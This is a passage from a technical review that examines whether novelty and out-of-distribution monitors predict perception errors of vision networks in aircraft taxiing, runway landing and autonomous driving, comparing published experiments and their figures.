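A score that separates novel images from familiar ones may not show which novel images are likely to cause errors. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores of several kinds of novel image for models trained on CIFAR-10. Mirrored images, which are still easy to recognise, scored close to the familiar ones, and so did images altered by an attack designed to cause errors. Butterflies and handwritten digits scored as more novel.

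### The case for novelty detection

A classifier always mislabels an input from a class it was not trained on, so an alarm on such an input is never false. Jaeger and colleagues found that dedicated novelty scores can beat the softmax score on these inputs. Novelty labels are therefore a reasonable choice when new classes are the main danger, as for a medical classifier that may receive images of a disease absent from its training data.

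A second argument, from *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), is that some covariate shifts produce images that a network should not be expected to handle, and that a monitor should reject its predictions on them as unreliable. Even if the network makes small errors on half the images from a severe snowstorm, that may reflect luck more than competence, and an engineer might prefer to reject all of its predictions on them. The argument is weaker for mild changes, and the paper acknowledges that no universal boundary separates changes a network should tolerate from changes a monitor should flag.

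The strongest practical argument for novelty scores is that developers can't collect errors from conditions they haven't anticipated. A monitor trained on errors in fog may miss a flooded runway, but a novelty score needs no examples of flooding to respond to it. An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates the risk of relying on examples. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

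However, novelty scores also miss some kinds of novelty. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool with 19 monitors and compares nearly all of them on a network that classifies handwritten digits. A score based on gradients detected random noise best, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its AUROC for digits with inverted colours was 0, meaning that it ranked every inverted digit as more familiar than every normal one. The Mahalanobis distance detected the inverted digits perfectly but was no better than chance at detecting increased contrast. Success on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a score will detect conditions nobody anticipated.

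Guérin and colleagues recommend including novel images in the test and labelling each one by whether the network gets it wrong.

### Regression under real-world shift

Gustafsson and colleagues provide the benchmark closest to a taxiing network's task. Each of their networks estimates one number from a 64 × 64 image, such as the number of cells in a microscope picture or the volume of a heart chamber in an ultrasound scan. Six of the 12 datasets use synthetic images and six use real ones. The shifts in the real-image datasets include satellite images of new countries, tissue samples from another hospital and skin photographs from another continent.

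Each network outputs an estimate and an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The team adjusted the intervals to contain the true value on exactly 90% of validation images, then measured coverage, the share of test images whose true value fell inside the interval. If we treat the interval as the error bound, a true value outside it is a violation.

Without a shift, coverage stayed very close to 90%. On the real datasets, none of the five standard methods reached 90%. The best coverage on skin photographs was about 82%, and most methods covered 55–70% of the tissue samples. Conformal prediction also fell short, as expected when conditions change. Ensembles were among the better methods, but their coverage dropped to 59% on one synthetic dataset with a shift.

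The team then added novelty scores computed from the networks' features. For one score, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the training features and rejected images in low-density regions, with a threshold that accepted 95% of validation images. This worked very well on synthetic images. In one test, they trained the network on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested it on images with 1 to 200. Coverage was about 54% across all test images. The monitor accepted 54% of the images, and coverage on those was 89%.

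The result was very different for heart volumes. The networks had trained on scans of the contracted heart and then had to estimate the larger volume just before contraction. The monitor rejected 29% of the scans, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. The rounded figures allow us to estimate the monitor's performance in both tests:

| | Cell counts | Heart volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Violations among rejected images | 87% | 32% |
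| Violations among accepted images | 11% | 25% |
| Recall | 87% | 34% |
| False-alarm rate | 11% | 27% |

On the heart scans, the monitor detected that something had changed, but the scans it rejected were only slightly more likely to be violations than the ones it accepted. Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why synthetic and real images differ so much. They suggest real images may need a better model of the feature distribution than a simple Gaussian mixture. A monitor that works almost perfectly on synthetic images may add very little on real ones. This matters for taxiing because many of the tests use a simulator.

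The basic lesson from classification, that novelty labels can mislead, carries over to regression, and so do the feature scores that need no classes.

An image from a class the network was not trained on guarantees a classification error, but a strange image of a runway does not guarantee an error in estimating position, because there is still a right answer that the network could give. The closest equivalent to a new class is an image with no usable information about position, such as one from a covered lens, and even then the network may be right by chance.

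The softmax score cannot be used for regression, because an ordinary regression network outputs no probabilities. Gustafsson and colleagues found that the nearest substitute, a predicted variance, was consistently worse than feature density for deciding which images to reject. By contrast, Jaeger and colleagues found that for classifiers under covariate shift, scores based on the network's output did better than those based on feature density.

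A classifier's score can rank inputs in the wrong order when applied to another kind of output. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested novelty scores on networks that predict patients' survival from medical scans, with a separate output for the risk in each time interval. The networks tended to predict higher risks when the scanner settings changed. In several of the scores, large outputs indicate familiarity, so these scores could rate the unfamiliar scans as more familiar than the ordinary ones.

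## Evidence from aircraft taxiing and landing

Two aircraft experiments tested whether novelty monitors could predict a vision network's errors. In the first, one score appeared to predict a taxiing network's errors almost perfectly. In the second, a simpler monitor flagged correct and incorrect runway detections at nearly the same rate.

### SCOD on TaxiNet

Sharma and colleagues, who developed SCOD, the score based on weights that the training data do not determine, reported the favourable result. They trained their version of TaxiNet on X-Plane images of clear weather at 9 am. They then tested how well each method separated familiar images from novel ones, which showed cloudy weather, the afternoon or the evening.

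| Method | AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| SCOD, whole network | 0.995 | 18 ms |
| SCOD, last layers only | 1.000 | 7 ms |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 1.000 | 31 ms |
| Laplace approximation | 0.994 | 107 ms |
| Local ensemble | 0.842 | 14 ms |

The Laplace approximation draws random sets of weights that are plausible given the training data and runs the network with each, which makes it slow. A local ensemble, despite its name, uses only one network. Like SCOD, it measures how much the output changes when the weights move in directions that the training data barely constrain. However, it estimates the constrained directions from small random batches of data, which Sharma and colleagues suspect makes the estimate worse. Restricting SCOD to the last 15% of the layers left enough memory to track 20 directions instead of seven, which may explain part of its improvement.

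These figures use novelty labels, and the time of day and the weather would have been enough to separate the same images perfectly. The test doesn't show how many of the novel images TaxiNet misread.

### Ranking errors or recognising the afternoon

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test with error labels, using images from the morning and afternoon of a clear day. The network had trained only on morning images. A frame counted as positive if the Mahalanobis distance between the network's estimate and the true state exceeded 0.5. If both outputs have unit variance, as in ordinary squared-error training, this threshold is close to an error of 0.5 m, because a heading error of 3 degrees is only 0.05 radians.

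SCOD's AUROC was again very high, similar to that of the deep ensemble and better than that of the other methods that work with an already trained network. The afternoon images were still brightly lit, so the shift was fairly subtle.

A score could produce this result by ranking errors correctly within the morning and within the afternoon, or just by distinguishing afternoon images from morning ones, if the network fails on the afternoon images. In the second case, the AUROC would depend on how often the network fails in each condition, as in the example of clear and foggy frames. Suppose the test has equal numbers of morning and afternoon frames and the network violates the bound on 1% of the morning frames.

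| Afternoon frames that are violations | AUROC from recognising the afternoon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.99 |

Detecting that an image was taken in the afternoon is therefore enough to predict an error only if the network fails on almost every afternoon frame. Some evidence suggests that a network trained only on morning images does fail badly later in the day. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace, in which engineers deliberately ran such a network at 4 pm to simulate unsafe behaviour.

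The tests by Fremont and colleagues suggest a more mixed picture, although their network had different training data. Its failures on clear afternoons appeared and disappeared with the aircraft's shadow. If that shadow also makes an image look novel, SCOD could rank errors among afternoon images too, because it would be responding to the same feature that accompanied the failures.

The result is least informative about errors in the morning. Only about 1% of the violations in the 90% row are morning frames, so the AUROC would fall by no more than about 0.01 even if SCOD scored all of them below every harmless frame. Yet these are the only violations an aircraft would have if it taxied only in the conditions its network was trained on. Fremont and colleagues found failures at favourable times of day as well, for example when the aircraft started at an extreme angle or far from the centreline.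 Sharma and colleagues don't report morning results separately, so their test can't show whether SCOD would catch such errors.

### Runway detection on unaltered images

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a small, fast object detector that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It made a mistake on 20.2% of the 2,212 unaltered test images. The monitors work as follows:

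- The position monitor rejects an image if the aircraft is outside a set landing cone, for example more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or rolled by more than 10 degrees.
- The image-statistics monitor checks brightness, saturation, entropy and edge amount.
- The feature monitor is a box monitor on values from the detector's last layer.

The image-statistics monitor caught errors on 4.1% of all images and rejected another 15.0% that the detector had read correctly. To see whether it can tell the two apart, we divide each figure by the share of images of that kind:

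errors flagged = 0.041 / 0.202 ≈ 20%

correct images flagged = 0.150 / 0.798 ≈ 19%

The same calculation for the other monitors gives:

| Monitor | Errors flagged | Correct images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% |
| Features | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

An alarm from the image-statistics monitor barely helps predict whether the detector is wrong. The monitor's gap of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 2 points, even if we treat the images as independent. The feature monitor's gap of 11.5 points is nearly six times its standard error. The true uncertainty is larger because images of the same runway resemble each other, but the feature monitor probably still does better than chance.

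The image-statistics monitor also raised far more alarms than expected from its threshold. With the 1% cut-off that Dario and colleagues give as an example, it would flag at most 4% of its training images, but it flagged 19% of the test images. The test runways were all new, and some test images lay outside the landing cone, so it probably scored many ordinary landing images as novel.

The feature monitor examines only the boxes the detector draws, so it probably can't flag an image without one. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct. These figures imply that it drew no box on at least 10% of the images, which is roughly half of the images with errors. That would limit the monitor's recall to about 50%. But an image without a box may be less dangerous than one with a misplaced box, because the landing system has no false position to act on.

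The gain from combining the monitors is nearly the sum of their individual gains, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. But random alarms would add up in much the same way. If three monitors with the individual rates in the table raised alarms independently, together they would flag 51% of the errors and 40% of the correct images. The actual combination flagged 48% and 39%.

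The position monitor needs the aircraft's position from a sensor such as satellite navigation and its attitude from inertial sensors. An aircraft with that information could also check the detector more directly, by calculating roughly where the runway should appear in the image and comparing the detector's box with that location.

### Runway detection on corrupted images

The image-statistics monitor caught a much larger share of errors on corrupted images. Under Gaussian noise of any strength, and under medium or strong defocus blur, it missed none, but it also rejected practically every correct image. The table shows the percentages of wrong and correct images that each monitor flagged, for nine of the 15 corruptions.

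| Corruption | Images with errors | Image statistics: wrong / correct | Features: wrong / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37 / 41 | 21 / 10 |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76 / 79 | 22 / 12 |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96 / 94 | 27 / 13 |
| Slight brightening | 28% | 85 / 80 | 23 / 12 |
| Light defocus blur | 25% | 30 / 35 | 22 / 11 |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100 / 100 | 22 / 20 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16 / 22 | 16 / 18 |
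| Light noise | 32% | 100 / 100 | 12 / 17 |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100 / 100 | 6 / 46 |

The monitor's false alarms were clearest in heavy fog, where the detector still read 71% of images correctly but the monitor rejected 94% of those correct outputs. In six of the 15 conditions, including medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor flagged images the detector had read correctly more often than ones it had misread. At best, under slight brightening, it flagged misread images about 5 percentage points more often than correctly read ones. The monitor responds strongly to how corrupted an image is, but among equally corrupted images it can't pick out the ones the detector misreads.

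The feature monitor kept some ability to predict errors under fog and brightening but lost it under noise. Under heavy noise, it flagged 46% of the images the detector got right but only 6% of those it got wrong. A likely reason is that the detector drew no box on most of the images it got wrong, so the monitor had nothing to examine.

Dario and colleagues accept a large loss of availability on corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. Their specification also limits the system to clear daylight without fog or rain, so a monitor that rejects foggy images is enforcing the specification. This is a reasonable defence of rejecting images with heavy fog, but it does not explain why the monitor also rejected 19% of the unaltered images for which the system's output was correct. Dario and colleagues conclude that none of their monitors yet leaves the system available often enough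 for safety-critical use.

The monitor was deliberately simple, to illustrate the principle, and a richer model of the images might do better. The detector was also small, and the rule for counting a box as correct was strict. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on brightness and similar statistics to predict errors, and weaker evidence against novelty scores in general.

### Why the two results differ

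The experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Sharma and colleagues | Dario and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate cross-track and heading error | Draw a box around the runway |
| Score | Dependence on undetermined weights | Four image statistics |
| Conditions | Clear morning and afternoon, after training on mornings | New runways, with and without corruption |
| Violation | Error above 0.5 | Any missed or misplaced box |
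| Results | All frames together | Each condition separately |

How results are reported may matter as much as which score is used. If we pooled Dario and colleagues' unaltered images with the copies with heavy noise, the image-statistics monitor would catch 84% of all errors with a false-alarm rate of 34%, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Its AUROC would be 0.90 if it were evaluated against novelty labels instead of error labels. Yet within each set, the monitor predicts errors no better than chance.

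SCOD may still be better than a brightness check, because it depends on how the network processes an image. The feature monitor also does, and it was the only one of Dario and colleagues' monitors that did clearly better than chance on unaltered images. A fair comparison would require running both scores on the same network and reporting results for each condition.

### Novelty monitors in run-time assurance

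In run-time assurance, monitors check a component that engineers can't fully verify and switch the vehicle to a safe behaviour if needed. Collins Aerospace demonstrated this for taxiing and reports using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and a learned component with a simulated defect.

Cofer describes four monitors. Three estimate the aircraft's cross-track error without the network. One integrates the velocity from satellite navigation, another finds the centreline with conventional image processing, and the third integrates the measured acceleration. The system selects the estimate with the highest confidence and orders the aircraft to slow down or stop if its predicted cross-track error becomes unsafe. The fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. Its only listed purpose is to let the aircraft recover from a temporary order to slow down or stop.

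This is a cautious use of a novelty score. If the monitor misses a violation, the aircraft may return to normal speed too early, but the other monitors still track its position. If it raises a false alarm, the aircraft taxis slowly for longer. The slides show interventions with a network trained on morning data and run at 4 pm, and with another trained on afternoon data and run at noon, but they give no detection rates for the novelty monitor.

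Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, describe a novelty monitor for a prototype taxiing system. It is probably the one in the Collins demonstration, since their university was a partner in that project. It uses the encoder of a variational autoencoder to turn each image into a code z of κ numbers, then computes

confidence = exp(−‖z‖² / (2κ))

The confidence is 1 when the code is zero and falls as the code moves away from zero. If the codes of familiar images follow the standard normal distribution that training pushes them towards, ‖z‖² is about κ on average, so a typical familiar image has a confidence of about 0.61. The formula leaves out the reconstruction error, so a strange image gets high confidence if its code is near zero.

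Byun and Rayadurgam show example frames of normal taxiing, the end of the runway, skid marks and the runway's edge. The confidence roughly followed how common each kind of scene was in the training data. A novelty score should do this, but a rare scene does not necessarily cause a perception error. TaxiNet coped with an artificial tyre mark, so low confidence on skid marks could well be a false alarm. Byun and Rayadurgam did not compare the confidence with perception errors, and they list evaluating it as future work. Other researchers have since calibrated an autoencoder's score against measured errors on simulated taxiing images.

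There are also aviation-specific reasons not to give a novelty score a larger role. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor should have a higher level of assurance than the function it watches. This is hard to achieve if the monitor is a neural network trained on images. The paper also notes that monitors for inputs from outside the operating domain assume that engineers can define that domain completely, which can be a problem for perception. Dario and colleagues ran into this problem in their own data, where only 64% of the original training images fell inside the landing cone.

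### Newer monitors for landing

Some recent work on landing avoids novelty and checks whether the network's outputs are consistent with each other. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway in an image and to give a standard deviation for each coordinate. They warn that on out-of-distribution images the network may be confident and badly wrong, so they do not rely on its stated uncertainty alone. They borrow a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite:

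1. From the four predicted corners and the known dimensions of the runway, the system finds the aircraft position and attitude that fit best.
2. It calculates where the corners should appear from that position.
3. It measures the differences from the predicted corners, scales them by the predicted standard deviations, and adds up their squares.
4. If the sum is too large for a chi-square distribution, it rejects the estimate.

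Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude have six unknowns, so the distribution has two degrees of freedom. If the predicted standard deviations are right, 1% of good frames have a sum above 9.2. The network was slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, a threshold of 9.2 would reject about 4% of good frames.

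The test case came from a real mistake in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same mistake into their validation images, the resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. This check can catch an error in a familiar image, where a novelty score would not be expected to rise.

However, the check can miss corner errors that are perfectly correlated, because they can match a different aircraft position exactly. For small errors, we can split the eight coordinate errors into a part that some change of position or attitude would explain and a remainder that no such change can explain. The first part shifts the position estimate, but the check detects only the remainder, which does not shift it. The method works because most faults, such as a misplaced far end, contain both parts.

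Another monitor examines what the network has recognised in the image. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to monitor a network's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) respond to this guidance in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, using a network that also locates runway corners. They split its internal features into 512 recurring patterns and describe each small patch of an image with about eight of them.

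The training images come from a flight simulator and three sources of satellite or aerial imagery. Valentin and colleagues call a pattern content if it appears about equally often in all four sources, and style otherwise. Content patterns include threshold markings and tarmac edges, while style patterns include rendering artefacts. Content patterns accounted for about 82% of the total weight in the network's output. The monitor is a simple classifier that checks which patterns are present and rejects an image if it contains too few of the useful ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the 512 patterns.

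Valentin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope detection, but their labels do not depend on the network's errors. They labelled crops for rejection if all four runway corners were missing, which made the task impossible, and labelled every crop that contained the runway as acceptable. They also trained the classifier on examples of both kinds, which a novelty score does not need. The result shows that the monitor can detect whether an image contains a runway.

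The monitor's test does not show whether the monitor can tell when the network locates a visible runway badly, which is the harder problem. On test images where the runway was visible, the median error was 1.9 pixels and the mean was 4.4, because a minority of images had very large errors. In a typical approach, errors above two pixels can shift the estimated aircraft position by hundreds of metres. Valentin and colleagues consider the median error acceptable, but the images with the largest errors are all labelled "acceptable" in the monitor's test.

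A monitor can separate wrong outputs from correct ones within a single condition if it has more information than the network it checks. In the drone-landing experiment by Guerin and colleagues, the simplest monitor re-examines each proposed landing spot at full camera resolution, whereas the first pass uses a lower-resolution image.

| Images | Unsafe spots rejected | Safe spots rejected |
|---|---|---|
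| Unaltered | 81.6% | 10.5% |
| Changed brightness | 86.3% | 16.5% |
| Fog | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Motion blur | 94.1% | 50.5% |

The task is different, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for runway detection. But in every row the monitor rejected unsafe spots much more often than safe ones, which the image-statistics monitor did not do in any condition. The monitor did worst under motion blur, probably because a closer look at a blurred image adds little detail. On blurred images, it rejected half of the safe spots and added less than a fifth as much to the safety of the chosen landing spot as it did on unaltered images.

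## Evidence from lane keeping and road scenes

Most lane-keeping experiments count crashes and road departures instead of measuring the perception error on each frame. In simulation, novelty scores predicted most of the failures in bad weather or poor light. They did worse when a badly trained network failed in familiar sunny conditions. On ordinary scenes, they predicted missed detections of people and vehicles little better than chance.

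### SelfOracle's results

SelfOracle is the autoencoder monitor that gets its threshold from a gamma distribution. Stocco and Calzana tested it with three steering networks: NVIDIA's DAVE-2 and two other publicly available networks, Epoch and Chauffeur. Each network drove three simulated tracks under eight sets of conditions, for a total of 72 two-lap simulations. One set matched the training images. The other seven added a day-night cycle, one kind of weather (rain, snow or fog), or both.

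The monitor had to predict crashes and road departures. Stocco and Calzana divided each recording into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. A failure counted as predicted only if the alarm came in a window that ended 50 frames before the failure. This is more than four seconds, enough for the car to travel over 50 m at its top speed of 30 mph. They left out the 60 frames after each failure, when the car might not yet be safely back on the road.

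The table shows results for several ways of computing the score. The percentage after each name is the false-alarm rate the team accepted when setting the threshold.

| Score | Failures anticipated | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, familiar conditions | Precision in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 5% | 77% | 12% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Variational autoencoder, 1% | 56% | 5% | 0.2% | 32% |
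| Simple autoencoder, 5% | 72% | 11% | 5.2% | 30% |
| Simple autoencoder, 1% | 60% | 5% | 0.2% | 34% |
| Prediction from earlier frames, 5% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 32% |
| DeepRoad, 5% | 33% | 10% | 5.4% | 12% |

DeepRoad is an older method that uses the features of a general image classifier to measure how far an image is from the training images. In familiar conditions, the autoencoders' false-alarm rate was close to 5% when the gamma threshold was set for 5%, and well below 1% when it was set for 1%. The SelfOracle paper's introduction pairs the headline figure of 77% of failures anticipated with a 1% false-alarm rate in normal driving, but the detailed results give a rate of 4.6% at the setting that produced the 77%. With the 1% threshold, SelfOracle anticipated only 56% of failures.

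The fifth row shows that a score can rank frames well and still miss most failures if its threshold is too high. The score comes from a network that predicts each frame from the ones before it. Its AUROC was 0.92, about the same as the variational autoencoder's, but it flagged only a tenth of the failures in advance because the threshold fitted to familiar frames was too high.

Results also depended on which network was driving. Chauffeur was the most reliable, with failures following 1.4% of its windows in changed conditions, compared with 4.4% for DAVE-2 and 5.3% for Epoch. SelfOracle predicted 81% of Chauffeur's failures and 76% of each other network's, but only 20% of its alarms were correct when Chauffeur was driving, compared with about a third for the other two. SelfOracle reacts to the same weather whichever network is driving, so more of its alarms are false when the network drives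 well in that weather.

### Time spent in alarm

The false-alarm rates in changed conditions leave out most of the time the monitor spent in alarm. Stocco and Calzana assumed that the first alarm would start a safe manoeuvre, so they counted each run of consecutive false alarms only once.

Their results contain enough information to undo this. One variant never raised an alarm, so its counts give the total number of harmless windows in changed conditions, which is 16,242. The variational autoencoder with the 5% threshold stayed silent on 7,622 of them. If the rest were all in alarm, as the counting rule implies, we get the following rates:

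| Threshold | Windows before a failure in alarm | Harmless windows in alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 53% |
| 1% | 56% | 31% |

An ROC curve through these two points can't have an area above about 0.81, but the reported AUROC is 0.92. Counting each run once makes sense for a car that hands control to a driver at the first alarm. It makes less sense for a car that slows down for as long as the alarm lasts, because that car would drive slowly through half of the harmless windows in changed conditions.

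SelfOracle's lead of up to six seconds comes from a separate test, in which the team lengthened the gap between the alarm window and the failure to as much as 60 frames and performance fell only slightly. Stocco and Calzana advise caution, because the injected anomalies grew smoothly by design and the tracks always contained a fairly high level of them. Light and weather changed in 60-second cycles, so conditions six seconds before a crash were much like those at the crash. A sensor that measured only snowfall intensity could also have given an early warning. The experiment is good evidence that SelfOracle detects worsening conditions, but weak evidence that it can tell which frames the network misreads.

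### Failures in familiar sunshine

A novelty score faces a harder test when the weather stays the same and the network itself is faulty. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) included such a test by running versions of DAVE-2 with deliberate faults, such as wrongly labelled training images or a badly chosen learning rate, in the familiar sunny conditions. They discarded versions that failed all the time and kept 20 laps, which produced about two thirds of the study's 349 failures. The rest came from 21 laps in severe weather and lighting, taken from the SelfOracle experiment, and 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow.

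ThirdEye, the monitor being tested, uses attention maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle. It smooths each map by averaging the maps of 20 noisy copies of the image. In one of its two best versions, the score is the average change between the maps of consecutive frames, on the assumption that a confident network's attention shifts little from one frame to the next. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest score in a short window exceeds a threshold fitted to sunny driving.

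ThirdEye predicted nearly all the failures of the faulty networks, even three seconds ahead. SelfOracle predicted 97% of them one second ahead, 70% at two seconds and 54% at three. In one example, a faulty network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on. ThirdEye's score rose sharply a few seconds before the car left the road. SelfOracle's reconstruction error crossed the threshold only afterwards, when the camera was showing the scenery beside the track, because the earlier images contained little novelty to detect.

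Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, repeated the comparison on the same kinds of drives and added two uncertainty scores: the variance of a deep ensemble, and the variance over repeated runs with random units switched off (dropout), as in the scale-car tests. The table gives recall and precision at each monitor's best threshold, averaged over warning times of one, two and three seconds.

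| Monitor | Severe weather and light: recall / precision | Milder weather: recall / precision | Faulty networks in sunshine: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |

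SelfOracle did well in severe weather, where images look very different from those in the training set. It did badly on the faulty networks, where its recall fell from 82% when predicting one second ahead to 41% at three seconds. The ensemble of five was the fastest monitor, taking 2.5 ms per image compared with 12.8 ms for SelfOracle. ThirdEye was about a hundred times slower than the ensembles.

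The ensembles succeeded even though their members were not the networks that failed. Grewal and colleagues trained new copies of DAVE-2, kept only those that could drive several laps without trouble, and apparently had them score images recorded while the other networks drove. The ensemble members' disagreement therefore can't have directly measured the faulty network's error. A likely explanation is that the faulty network had already steered the car to an unusual position or angle, and the healthy networks predicted different steering corrections. An autoencoder may still reconstruct the image well, since it shows a familiar road in sunshine.

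This would make the ensemble a check on each network. It could help if one network is badly trained, but probably not if all the networks share a gap in their training data.

The two sets of bad-weather results are weaker evidence about error. Both papers state that they counted false alarms only on sunny drives, though each also describes its precision as measured in anomalous conditions. If the false alarms come from sunny drives, a monitor that raised an alarm on every snowy frame would score perfectly on a snowy lap, however well the network was driving. Each set also had only one sunny lap, so a few alarms can change the precision greatly. This may be why precision in severe weather was 42% with ten networks and 100% with fifty.

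The choice of window matters as much as the choice of monitor. On a combined measure that gives recall more weight than precision, ThirdEye scored 85 and SelfOracle 57 in the 2022 study, but ThirdEye scored 66 and SelfOracle 75 in the 2024 one. In the later study, Grewal and colleagues matched the windows to each recording's actual frame rate instead of using a fixed 15 frames, and gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold. SelfOracle's 57 is probably too low, because its recall of 87% and precision of 23% in severe conditions imply a score of about 68, but the 2022 study reports 33. In that study, using the average score in each window instead of the highest cut SelfOracle's recall on the faulty networks from 74% to 24%. Averaging works for weather, which lasts for many frames, but it can hide a brief sign of trouble before a bend.

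### Recognising the domain without predicting accuracy

None of these studies compares novelty with the size of the error on individual frames. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, made that comparison for a network that labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They froze the trained network and added a second decoder, which learned to reconstruct the image from the network's internal features. The novelty score is the quality of the reconstruction in decibels:

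PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE)

where PSNR stands for peak signal-to-noise ratio and MSE is the mean squared pixel error, so a low value indicates novelty.

The training set contained 2,392 synthetic images of streets and highways at dawn. The test set had 1,775 dawn images from other drives and 13,921 images from different seasons, weather and times of day. Most of the dawn images scored between 18 and 22 dB and most of the others between 13 and 20 dB, so the two groups' scores overlapped.

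Averaging the score over 50 consecutive images removed the overlap. This works because all 50 images come from the same conditions, so the average smooths out differences between individual scenes. But at the dataset's five images per second, each decision takes ten seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 m. The perfect separation is also based on fairly little data, because 1,775 dawn images make only about 35 separate runs of 50.

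Sämann and Gross then compared the score with the network's accuracy on each image, measured as intersection over union averaged over classes. Accuracy was much lower outside the training domain, as expected. Within the dawn images, however, accuracy rose by only about 0.001 per decibel, or 0.004 across the whole range from 18 to 22 dB, on a scale from 0 to 1. Outside the training domain, images with better reconstructions had lower accuracy.

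Darkness and fog could explain the reversal. Both remove detail from an image, which makes it easier to reconstruct and harder to segment. The score could identify a change of domain but was almost useless for ranking errors within a domain. Averaging over 50 images (ten seconds) strengthened the expected relation among the dawn images, but an average can't show which frame was bad.

A slow but reliable domain detector could still be useful. If engineers know that a network is unreliable at night, a detector that takes ten seconds to notice nightfall may be fast enough to hand over to another system. That delay would be too long for a violation that begins at a single junction.

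Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, also aimed to detect novelty. They used two scores. One came from a variational autoencoder, and the other from deep support vector data description, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores a new input by its distance from that point. They then used a conformal method to compare each new score with the scores of familiar inputs, which let them control how often familiar inputs set off an alarm.

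In simulation, the method raised very few false alarms, detected novel inputs quickly and ran about as fast as the driving system's learned components. Cai and Koutsoukos mention that novel inputs may lead to large errors, but their stated aim is to detect the novel inputs. As with SelfOracle's threshold, the false-alarm rate is calibrated for familiar inputs, not for inputs that the system perceives accurately.

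### Comparison with monitors trained on failures

Two 2026 studies of object detectors compared novelty scores directly with monitors trained on examples of the detector's failures. In both, an image or frame counts as a failure if the detector missed at least one relevant object.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, 2026) studied a detector that looks for people in ordinary photographs. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. They trained it on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. They also fitted three novelty scores to photographs in which the detector had found everyone. The first checks whether correlations between features stay within their usual range, the second measures how much of the features lies outside the main directions of variation, and the third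 is the distance to the nearest neighbours.

The table gives the AUROC for predicting a missed person. The shifted images are cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Feature correlations | 0.525 | 0.524 |
| Unusual directions | 0.533 | 0.662 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.543 | 0.689 |
| Trained on failures | 0.929 | 0.803 |

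On ordinary photographs, the novelty scores were barely better than chance at predicting the detector's errors. A photograph of a crowd may be familiar but contain many people the detector could miss. Two of the three scores improved on shifted images, where unfamiliarity and error occur together more often. The trained monitor became less accurate on those images but still outperformed the novelty scores on average.

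Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how many people the detector found in the images that each monitor accepted, with thresholds set to reject 5% of the safe images in the validation set. In ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people without a monitor, about 65% with the novelty scores, and 84.5% with the trained monitor. But on sketches, two of the novelty scores did better than the trained monitor (34.1% and 32.7%, compared with 29.5%). Novelty scores seem to work better for extreme changes of style because the trained monitor's training examples contain little information about such failures.

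Failure labels alone did not explain the trained monitor's advantage. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only DINO's features reached 69.1% on ordinary photographs. Those features describe the scene but not how the detector processed it.

The gap between the two approaches was much smaller in driving data. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested monitors on a detector that uses lidar, which measures distances to surrounding objects with a laser. A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 11 m wide and 50 m long in front of the car. The detector failed on 15% of the 6,019 test frames.

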